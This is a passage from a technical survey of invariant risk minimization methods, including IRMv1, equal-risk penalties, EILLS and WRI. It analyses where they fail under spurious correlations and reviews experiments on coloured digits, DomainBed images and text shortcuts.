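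Calibration requires, for example, that label 1 occur 70% of the time in each environment among inputs with a prediction of 0.7. A calibrated predictor has a zero IRMv1 derivative under squared loss, because its errors average to zero at each value of the prediction. A predictor with a zero derivative may still be uncalibrated, since errors at different values can cancel. Calibration corresponds more closely to IRM with unrestricted classifiers. If $f$ is calibrated, no function of $f$ predicts the label better than $f$, so $f$ can serve as the representation and the identity function as the classifier.

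In the example with $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the predictor $a\,x_{\text{inv}} + b\,x_{\text{spu}}$ has the IRMv1 derivative

$$2\left[a^2 - a + b^2 + 2b(a-1)\mu + 2b^2\mu^2\right].$$

The table gives the risks and derivatives of four predictors, with the risk in a new environment where the spurious relation reverses.

| Predictor | Risk, $\mu = 1$ | Risk, $\mu = 2$ | Derivative, $\mu = 1$ | Derivative, $\mu = 2$ | Risk, $\mu = -1$ |
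|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{inv}}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| $-0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

IRMv1 rules out the second predictor, which the equal-risk condition selected. Only the other three predictors have zero derivatives in both environments. The zero predictor meets this condition because rescaling it changes nothing, but its high risk then rules it out.

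The third predictor is a more serious problem. Its average risk is 1, the same as the invariant predictor's, so the IRMv1 objective has the same value for both at every $\lambda$. This tie occurs for any two different values $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that don't sum to zero, because exactly one predictor that uses the spurious feature then has zero derivatives, and its average risk is always 1. If the risk is pooled over all examples instead, the choice between the two predictors depends on how much data comes from each environment. For example, if 60% of the examples came from the second environment, the third predictor's pooled risk would be 0.9 and IRMv1 would select it.

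Requiring calibration does not help here, because $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]$ is a multiple of $f$ for Gaussian variables with mean zero, so a zero derivative already implies calibration. Adding a third environment helps because the derivative is quadratic in $\mu$ and can be zero at three different values of $\mu$ only if $b = 0$.

### Combining IRMv1 with equal risk

No predictor that uses the spurious feature passes both tests in the table. This holds more generally in the linear-Gaussian model, provided the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. A zero derivative means that $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$, so the risk simplifies to

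$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_e[fY].$$

Equal risk then makes $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ the same in every environment. The spurious features contribute $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\;w_{\text{spu}} \cdot \mu_e$ to this quantity, and the contribution of the invariant features does not change. It follows that

$$w_{\text{spu}} \cdot (\mu_i - \mu_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of environments.}$$

These equations are linear, unlike the quadratic equations for equal risk alone, so there are no accidental solutions to exclude. If the differences between the vectors $\mu_e$ span all $d_{\text{spu}}$ dimensions, which requires at least $d_{\text{spu}} + 1$ environments, then $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. This holds even if the noise in the spurious features differs between environments.

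### Where IRM fails

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM for classification. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the spurious features in environment $e$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each dimension. The learner sees the spurious and invariant features mixed together.

If the mixture is linear and there are at most $d_{\text{spu}}$ environments with linearly independent means, there is a unit vector $p$ for which $p \cdot \mu_e$ is the same positive multiple of $\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. The best coefficient for the combined feature $p \cdot x_{\text{spu}}$ is $2\,(p \cdot \mu_e)/\sigma_e^2$, so it is also the same in every environment. The classifier can therefore use this feature and still satisfy IRM's condition, and doing so lowers the training risk.

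For instance, if the two features have means of $(1, 2)$ in one environment and $(2, 1)$ in the other, all with variance 1, their normalised sum classifies about 98% of examples correctly in both environments. If both means changed sign, it would misclassify about 98% of examples.

The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features when they fall inside certain balls around the training means, and otherwise uses them as ERM would. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian samples lie at about the same distance from their mean, so moderately large balls contain almost all the training data. With 100 spurious dimensions and balls whose squared radius is twice the average squared distance, fewer than one example in a million falls outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means,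 almost every example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. Equal weighted risk would not protect against this either, because changing a predictor where there are almost no training data hardly affects its training losses.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a gap between IRM and IRMv1 in a problem with only two binary features, like the shape $S$ and colour $C$ of the coloured digits. Let $s$ be the average product of shape and label, and $\rho_e$ that of colour and label. Under squared loss, the predictor $aS + bC$ has a zero IRMv1 derivative if

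$$a^2 + b^2 - as + b\rho_e(2as - 1) = 0.$$

Setting $a = 1/(2s)$ removes the only term that depends on the environment. The equation then holds when $b^2 = \tfrac12 - 1/(4s^2)$, however reliable colour is, so adding environments cannot remove this solution.

Suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time, which gives $s = 0.8$, and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The predictor $0.625S + 0.331C$ then has an average training risk of 0.318, so IRMv1 selects it over the invariant predictor, whose risk is 0.36. If colour matched the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, the selected predictor would have a risk of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for ERM, so the penalty would have increased the risk.

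IRM with unrestricted classifiers excludes this predictor. The predictor's four possible outputs identify both shape and colour, so the best classifier to apply to them depends on how reliable colour is in each environment. IRMv1 allows the predictor because it tests only rescalings of the output. This extra solution exists only if shape matches the label at least 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST that rate is 75%, so the solution does not exist there under squared loss.

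Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is fragile to sampling error. In a finite sample, how often each label occurs with a given shape differs slightly between environments, so even the true invariant features fail a test for exact invariance.

### Least squares in every environment

Fan and colleagues (2024) proposed environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which requires more than one derivative to vanish. Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, give its objective as

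$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y - \beta \cdot X)^2\right] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\; \sum_e \left(\mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y - \beta \cdot X)\,X_j\right]\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero if the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected variable in every environment. This means $\beta$ is the least-squares solution on those variables in each environment separately.

The IRMv1 derivative is proportional to the sum of the same correlations, each multiplied by its coefficient $\beta_j$, so the terms can cancel. They cancel for the predictor $-0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$. In the first environment, $\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)X_j]$ is 1 for both features, so the terms are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which sum to zero. EILLS penalises each correlation separately, so it rules out this predictor.

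A spurious feature can still have the same least-squares coefficient in every environment. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a cause $X_0$ and the label noise each have variance 1, and the effect $X_1$ equals $a_eY + \eta$. They set $a_e$ to 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, and the variance of $\eta$ to 2 and 1.5 respectively. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 0.5 in both environments, but the risks are 1 and 1.5. Requiring equal risks therefore excludes $X_1$, while requiring only equal coefficients would not.

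This led Zhang and colleagues to require both: a set $S$ passes if its least-squares coefficients $\beta^{e,S}$ and its least-squares risk $\nu^{e,S}$ are the same in every environment. They measure violations with

$$I(S) = \sum_{e<f} \omega^{e,f}\left[\lVert\beta^{e,S} - \beta^{f,S}\rVert^2 + \rho\,(\nu^{e,S} - \nu^{f,S})^2\right],$$

where the weights $\omega^{e,f}$ sum to one. Their estimator minimises the pooled risk plus a multiple of $I(S)$ and a cost for each selected variable.

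They tested EILLS on this example with eight added noise variables, 500 observations per environment and small random changes to the parameters. Across 50 trials of 100 datasets each, EILLS frequently selected the spurious feature. This is probably because, with their penalty coefficient of 50, the population objective is only slightly lower for the cause alone (2.00) than for the cause and effect together (2.12), so sampling error can reverse the order.

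The objective of Zhang and colleagues' estimator is 1.5 for the true cause and at least 5.5 for any set that contains the spurious feature. Without the comparison of risks, the 5.5 would be 1.75, so the comparison accounts for most of the gap. But the example was built to show this advantage, and it does not indicate how often equal coefficients occur with unequal risks in real data.

Searching over sets also takes a lot of computation. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and the exact version of EILLS checks them all. In their larger simulations, Zhang and colleagues first screened the variables and limited EILLS to 15, because each run already took more than 10 seconds. Their own method, a mixed-integer program, can discard many subsets without checking them and still certify how close a solution is to the optimum.

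### The smallest invariant set

Even a perfect test of invariance would not single out the direct causes. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under three conditions, a set $S$ has the same $p_e(Y \mid X_S)$ in every environment exactly when it contains all the direct causes and no effect of the label, direct or indirect. The direct causes are thus the smallest invariant set, but not the only one. The conditions are:

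- No environment changes how the label depends on its causes.
- For any set that contains an effect of the label, the label's distribution given that set differs between some environments.
- The same is true of any set that omits a direct cause.

With unlimited data, all of these invariant sets give the same predictor, because once the direct causes are known, other variables that are not effects of the label add no information about it.

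The third condition is easy to violate. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause the label and $X_2$ causes $X_3$. The environments change the distributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not how $X_3$ depends on $X_2$. Both $\{X_1, X_3\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ are therefore invariant, so there is no single smallest invariant set. With all coefficients and noise variances equal to 1, the risk of $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is 2, compared with 1 for the direct causes, so choosing the invariant set with the lowest risk still selects the direct causes. If $X_3$ were unmeasured, a learner would have to use $X_2$, and its predictions could fail in a new environment that changed how $X_3$ depends on $X_2$.

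Patel checked the theorem on eight random models, each with eight input variables, three of which were direct causes of the label. With 1,000 samples, the test accepted the set of direct causes and rejected all its strict subsets in every model. It also accepted all the larger sets made by adding a variable that was not an effect of the label. But the direct causes were the smallest accepted set in only 75% of the models, because this result requires dozens of correct decisions at once.

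With 1,000 input variables and four direct causes, the smallest accepted set was exactly right in none of eight runs at 250 samples and in 38% of runs at 2,000 samples. A linear version of IRMv1 found none of the causes at any sample size, although IRMv1 was not designed to select variables.

### How different the environments must be

Zhou and colleagues give a rank condition for comparing whole conditional distributions. They assume $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$, standard normal invariant features, and spurious features $X_{\text{spu}} = \mu_eY + \eta$ with the same noise everywhere. Define

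$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank $d - k$, then, apart from exceptional parameter values, only one $k$-dimensional subspace gives the label the same conditional distribution in every environment. Full rank means that the differences between the vectors $\mu_e$ span every spurious direction, which requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments. Combining IRMv1 with equal risk required the same condition.

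The amount of data needed depends on how large the differences are. Let $\gamma$ measure the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. If the differences are also large enough in every direction, the critical number of samples per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Below half this number, every estimator has a large error in the worst case. Above twice this number, some estimator has an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Doubling $\gamma$ therefore reduces the data requirement as much as quadrupling the number of environments.

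In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. The standard setting had 4 invariant features out of 20, so random selection would achieve 20%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 70% to 100%. These results support the general trend but do not test the theorem, because the simulation had 4 environments and the rank condition would require 17.

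Zhou and colleagues also show that the problem may remain computationally impractical even with enough data. They construct problems with a one-dimensional invariant subspace. Exhaustive search can find this subspace from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can if a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. They motivate this hardness assumption with related results but do not derive it from them. In their construction, only one measured feature changes its relation to the label, and the change in correlation makes it easy to identify. The difficulty is finding the predictive direction among the remaining features, so the result concerns finding the invariant predictor more than removing spurious features.

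### Unequal noise and the amount of data

Conditional criteria can tolerate unequal noise without weights because they compare labels only among examples with the same features or the same prediction. In the example of the zeros and sevens, the invariant predictor outputs the true frequency of label 1 for each digit, which is the same in both environments, so it is calibrated in both and has zero IRMv1 derivatives even though its risks are unequal. Colour fails the calibration test because, among images in the colour associated with label 1, 68% have that label in environment 1 and 86% in environment 2. Calibration also excludes every constant predictor here, because label 1 is more common in environment 2, but IRMv1 still accepts the constant 0.

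Criteria that compare residuals lack this advantage. The linear version of invariant causal prediction and the method of Zhang and colleagues both assume that the label noise does not depend on the causes. In the earlier example with noise variance $x_{\text{inv}}^2$, the residual variances differ between environments, so the true cause would fail these criteria. Adding a comparison of risks excludes more spurious features but has the same weakness as unweighted equal risk.

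Equal risk is easier to estimate than calibration. It requires only the average loss in each environment, which training already computes. Calibration requires the average label at each value of the prediction, so each estimate uses fewer examples. With 1,000 examples spread evenly over ten values, the standard error of a label frequency near one half is 0.05 at each value, compared with 0.016 for the whole sample.

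Testing a full conditional distribution is harder still. Patel compared several tests on sets that were truly invariant, where a 5% test should reject 5% of the time. One plausible design rejected up to 50% of these sets, and another rejected almost all of them. The design Patel adopted rejected 6% to 9%, depending on the type of model. A variant of it came slightly closer to 5%, rejecting 4% to 8%, but it caught only 16% of the sets that wrongly included an effect of the label, compared with 28% for the adopted design. Large differences between environments make spurious features easier to expose, but they leave fewer comparable inputs for such tests.

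IRMv1 avoids conditional estimates by averaging over the whole dataset, and Wong and colleagues argue that it therefore needs more data under invariant covariate shift. If a predictor violates invariance only in a small region, the violation has little effect on the average gradient. If that region contains a share $p$ of the data, detecting the violation in the overall average takes about $1/p$ times as many examples as looking in that region alone, or 100 times as many if $p$ is 1%. V-REx also averages over all the data. Density weights help if the violation lies where the environments overlap, because they give those inputs more weight.

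Wong and colleagues support the argument with two toy experiments. In the first, which had a large shift, WRI quickly converged to an invariant classifier as the sample grew, while IRM kept selecting one that used the spurious feature. In theory, IRM should also find the invariant classifier with enough data, but it did not at the sample sizes they tried.

In the second, they varied the distance between the means of two distributions from 0 to 2 along the invariant feature. At each distance, they recorded the smallest penalty they found among classifiers that used the spurious feature slightly and had nearly the lowest training loss. The IRM penalty changed considerably with the distance, and the WRI penalty changed less. A penalty that varies as much as IRM's makes it hard to choose one $\lambda$ for different degrees of shift. This result doesn't establish how many examples either method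 needs, and Wong and colleagues prove no bound on that number.

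## Experiments on coloured digits and natural images

The toy experiments used data from simple, known distributions, but Wong and colleagues also trained neural networks on images. In their 2024 results, WRI was clearly the most accurate method on coloured digits with unequal noise, but on natural images it beat ERM by only half a percentage point.

### Coloured digits with unequal noise

HCMNIST is the version of Colored MNIST with four easy and six hard digits, and HCMNIST-CS adds invariant covariate shift. The table gives percent accuracy in the test environment, with standard errors over five random seeds. The last two rows are theoretical values derived from the noise rates.

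| Method | HCMNIST | HCMNIST-CS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 | −2.7 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 | −5.9 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | −9.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Best rule that uses only shape | 83 | 82 | −1 |
| Most accurate rule on the training data | 44 | 41 | −3 |

V-REx lost the most accuracy under the shift, which fits the penalties calculated for the idealised digits. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, while IRM's fell by only 1.1 times. WRI's accuracy hardly changed, though it stayed 7 or 8 points below that of the best rule that uses only shape.

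However, WRI also led V-REx by 7.7 points without the shift, when the invariant predictor's risks are equal even without weights. That lead must come from some other difference in training, or from chance, and the same cause may account for part of the 16.5-point lead under the shift. The 8.8-point increase in the lead is a better measure of what the weights contributed. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this increase is about 5.8 points, so five seeds are too few to establish the effect firmly.

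### Choosing a model with test data

Every method in these experiments has settings to tune, such as the penalty coefficient. Wong and colleagues chose among the trained models using a validation set from the test environment. They argue that validating on the training environments assumes the training and test data are similar, and WRI is meant for cases where they are not.

The choice of validation data matters a great deal on coloured digits. A rule that follows shape for the easy digits and colour for the rest is right 89% of the time in the HCMNIST training environments, compared with 83% for shape alone. Validation on training data would therefore select the rule that uses colour, even though it is right only 44% of the time in the test environment. Validation on test data would select shape, and may also explain why ERM scored about ten points above 44%, since it favours the ERM runs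 that happened to rely less on colour.

All four methods had the same access to test data, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But, as with the 2020 results for V-REx, it doesn't show how well a user could tune WRI without test data.

### A simulation with twenty dimensions

Wong and colleagues also generated data with five classes and ten invariant and ten spurious features, all Gaussian. The label was the class with the highest score, where each score was a linear function of the invariant features plus noise. They used four training environments and one test environment. They varied how far apart the environments' means were on the invariant features, how much the environments' covariances differed, and how consistently the spurious features predicted the label during training. In the last case, the spurious relation reversed at test time.

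These are some of the test accuracies, in percent:

| What varied | Setting | ERM | IRM | V-REx | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | Zero | 51.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| Distance between means | Medium | 51.5 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 54.4 |
| Distance between means | Largest | 54.8 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 56.1 |
| Difference in covariances | Largest | 51.7 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Consistency of spurious features | Lowest | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
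| Consistency of spurious features | Highest | 30.5 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.9 |

WRI had the highest average in 15 of the 16 settings, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Its standard errors ranged from 0.7 to 3.2 points, so most of the individual leads are within the error. Leading in nearly every setting is stronger evidence than any single lead, unless the settings shared the same random draws.

The results across settings give less support to the covariate-shift explanation. WRI's lead over V-REx was 3.4 points when the environments' means were equal and disappeared at the largest distance between them. Lack of overlap is unlikely to be the reason, because even at that distance the means of two environments were typically only about 1.3 standard deviations apart. When the spurious features were most consistent, all four methods scored about 30%, so none of them handled a spurious relation that barely changed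 during training.

The simulation does not test Theorem 1, which covers regression rather than classification and would require at least 11 environments for ten spurious features. The results therefore give some evidence of how WRI performs when accidental solutions may exist. However, they don't include a model trained on the invariant features alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement WRI achieved.

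### Natural images

DomainBed is a suite of image-classification datasets with several environments each. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in TerraIncognita they are wildlife cameras at different locations. Each environment serves in turn as the test environment.

Wong and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the training environments for each test. They then kept it fixed and trained small networks on its 32 or 64 output features with each method. These were the average accuracies, in percent:

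| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.5 | 84.7 | 64.5 | 51.2 | 33.5 | 62.0 |
| IRM | 76.7 | 84.7 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 22.7 | 60.1 |
| V-REx | 76.7 | 84.8 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 61.0 |
| WRI | 77.0 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 32.8 | 62.5 |
| CORAL | 76.5 | 85.1 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 33.5 | 62.5 |
| Mixup | 76.6 | 85.0 | 66.1 | 52.3 | 33.1 | 62.6 |

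CORAL matches the covariances of the learned features across environments, and Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples. Neither method is designed to find invariant features in the sense used here, but CORAL performed as well as WRI and Mixup performed slightly better.

Wong and colleagues call the performances similar. Most of WRI's lead over IRM and V-REx comes from DomainNet, where those two methods did badly and WRI was still below ERM. On the other four datasets, the averages for ERM, IRM, V-REx and WRI are within about 0.6 points of one another. This may be because these datasets don't combine unequal noise with invariant covariate shift, in which case V-REx has no particular disadvantage.

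Because the features are fixed, the experiment also does not test whether WRI would learn better features from the images. The researchers argue that features from ERM still contain the invariant information, so a method only has to use them well. WRI also has eleven settings of its own to tune, including $\kappa$, the coefficient on the log-density term. The default for $\kappa$ was 200, although the random search drew values only between 0.05 and 5. Unless the 200 is a misprint, the default run may have pushed the density estimates towards their upper bound and made the weights nearly constant.

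Half a point is also small compared with the variation between reruns of the same method. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of ERM and CORAL with a ResNet-50. On TerraIncognita, ERM scored 49.0%, up from a published 46.1%, while CORAL scored 41.6%, down from 47.6%. CORAL therefore went from 1.5 points ahead of ERM to 7.4 points behind it.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their own method, tail reweighting, with methods including V-REx and WRI, using five seeds. Tail reweighting had the best average on every metric. The comparison may have put WRI at a disadvantage because they ran it on fixed representations in the classification tasks.

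The similar scores on DomainBed are consistent with the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced the suite in 2020. They found that no method reliably beat ERM when they implemented ERM carefully and tuned all methods the same way.

### Detecting unfamiliar digits

WRI also produces density estimates, which could help a user detect inputs unlike the training data. To test this, Wong and colleagues trained models on the original Colored MNIST and then mixed normal test digits with flipped ones. They flipped some digits, such as 3 and 7, horizontally, and others, such as 6, vertically, choosing only flips unlikely to look like another real digit. They scored how familiar each image was using WRI's density estimate or, for the other methods, the model's confidence in its predicted class.

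The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random normal digit gets a higher score than a random flipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. WRI reached 0.595 ± 0.039, compared with 0.565 ± 0.017 for IRM, 0.539 ± 0.018 for ERM and 0.525 ± 0.014 for V-REx. With a threshold that accepted 20% of the flipped digits, WRI accepted 37% of the normal ones and ERM 25%.

The lead over ERM is only about 1.3 standard errors, and an AUROC of 0.595 is too low for a useful warning. The comparison also confounds the training method with the type of score. A density model fitted to the features of the ERM network would have been a better baseline.

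### When ERM is enough

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's strong results largely to careful model selection. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, look for the reason in the data. They state that the ERM solution for linear regression is an invariant predictor if two conditions hold:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
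- The linear relation between those causes and the label is the same in every environment and unaffected by confounders, mediators or other hidden variables.

The conclusion also requires that none of the inputs are effects of the label, but the conditions as worded allow such inputs. Without them, inputs other than the causes do not improve ERM's predictions, and an invariance penalty adds nothing. This supports using ERM in such cases, which may be common; Zheng and Teng suggest simple causal analyses in medicine and air quality as examples.

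Their second argument is that ERM gets closer to the invariant predictor as the training environments become more different. The main example is a regression with one cause and one effect of the label. If the label noise has variance 1 and the effect's own noise has average variance $\bar{c}$ over the pooled data, ERM gives the effect a coefficient of

$$\frac{1}{1+\bar{c}}.$$

In one dataset, the effect's noise variance was 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, so the coefficient is $1/3$. In another, the variance ranged from 1 to 30 across thirty environments, so the coefficient is about 0.06, and ERM came closer to the true model. But thirty identical environments with a variance of 15.5 would give the same coefficient. ERM improves here because the effect becomes a poor predictor, which doesn't require the environments to differ.

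Zheng and Teng also give two general bounds on the share of environments in which a predictor is far from the best one. They state the bounds for any predictor, however it was trained, but the bounds cannot hold that generally. With 1,000 environments and the largest shift the theorems allow, they would imply with 95% confidence that every predictor, even a classifier that is always wrong, is close to the best one in about 96% of environments. The bounds therefore need some further condition before they can support the argument.

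The experiments used Colored MNIST with two pairs of training environments. Test accuracies, in percent with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Colour wrong in 10% and 50% | Colour wrong in 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.5 ± 0.9 | 28.3 ± 1.6 |
| V-REx | 49.4 ± 2.2 | 28.0 ± 2.5 |
| IRM | 57.4 ± 4.8 | 15.2 ± 2.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5 ± 1.3 | 64.5 ± 1.3 |

ERM was much more accurate with the more different pair, but again the average reliability of colour also differed between the pairs. Colour agrees with the label in 70% of the pooled images for the first pair and 85% for the second, while shape agrees in 75%. The most accurate rule on the first pair therefore follows shape, so with enough data ERM could match the invariant predictor's decisions there. In practice, ERM still used colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images, ERM's accuracy in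 the test environment changed by 27 points on the first pair, while IRM's changed by 10.

V-REx scored nearly the same as ERM in both cases. On the second pair, the original Colored MNIST setting, it scored 28.0%, whereas Krueger and colleagues reported 68.7% in 2020. The penalty probably had little effect in the 2026 experiments, perhaps because of its timing, and the 2020 settings were tuned on the test set. The 2026 networks also learned less about shape in general, since the greyscale model reached only 64.5%, compared with 73.0% in 2020.

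### Shortcuts in text

An experiment on text gives stronger evidence for invariance penalties, though it tested IRMv1 and neither V-REx nor WRI. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a linear classifier on fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model. They created spurious features, or shortcuts, in three ways:

- **Caused by the label.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", that depended on the label.
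- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the shortcut.
- **Selection.** They kept mostly the examples in which an existing feature matched the label.

Each shortcut helped predict the label in two training environments, more strongly in one than in the other, but its relation to the label reversed in the test environment. The table lists test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

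| Shortcut | Amazon book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM was more accurate in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. It was 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data, because it ignored spurious features that still predicted the label there.

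Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the training environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength fixed, whereas both changed together in Zheng and Teng's experiments. IRM tended to do better as the difference grew. When there was no difference, IRM had no variation between environments to detect.

The researchers again used test data to choose the penalty coefficient. They tried four values and chose $\lambda = 100$ for all the main experiments because it gave the best or nearly the best test accuracy in 31 of 48 cases. They write that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM in this search, but in their table ERM beat the best version of IRM in all 12 confounding cases, by about 1 to 3 points. The main results show the opposite for confounding, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On news topics with a shortcut caused by the label, ERM also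 beat three of the four versions of IRM when there was no label noise and the signal in the text was clean enough to make the penalty unnecessary.

The fixed language model makes the task easier for IRM in one respect, because a linear classifier with 768 inputs cannot fit tens of thousands of noisy examples perfectly. The training loss therefore does not reach zero, and the penalty keeps its effect. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and is prone to overfitting through spurious features. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for language models whose parameters are also trained.

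One of two tests with more realistic shortcuts used the association between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. For ten pairs of professions, the data were sampled so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar descriptions, such as physician and nurse, where the text gives ERM fewer cues besides gender.

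The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. On reviews with a misleading name, IRM with $\lambda = 100$ scored 67.1% and ERM 57.4%. But on reviews without an inserted name, IRM scored 71.6% and ERM 75.9%. With $\lambda = 10$, IRM's overall test accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's 73.9%, but the model was much more sensitive to the names than with $\lambda = 100$.
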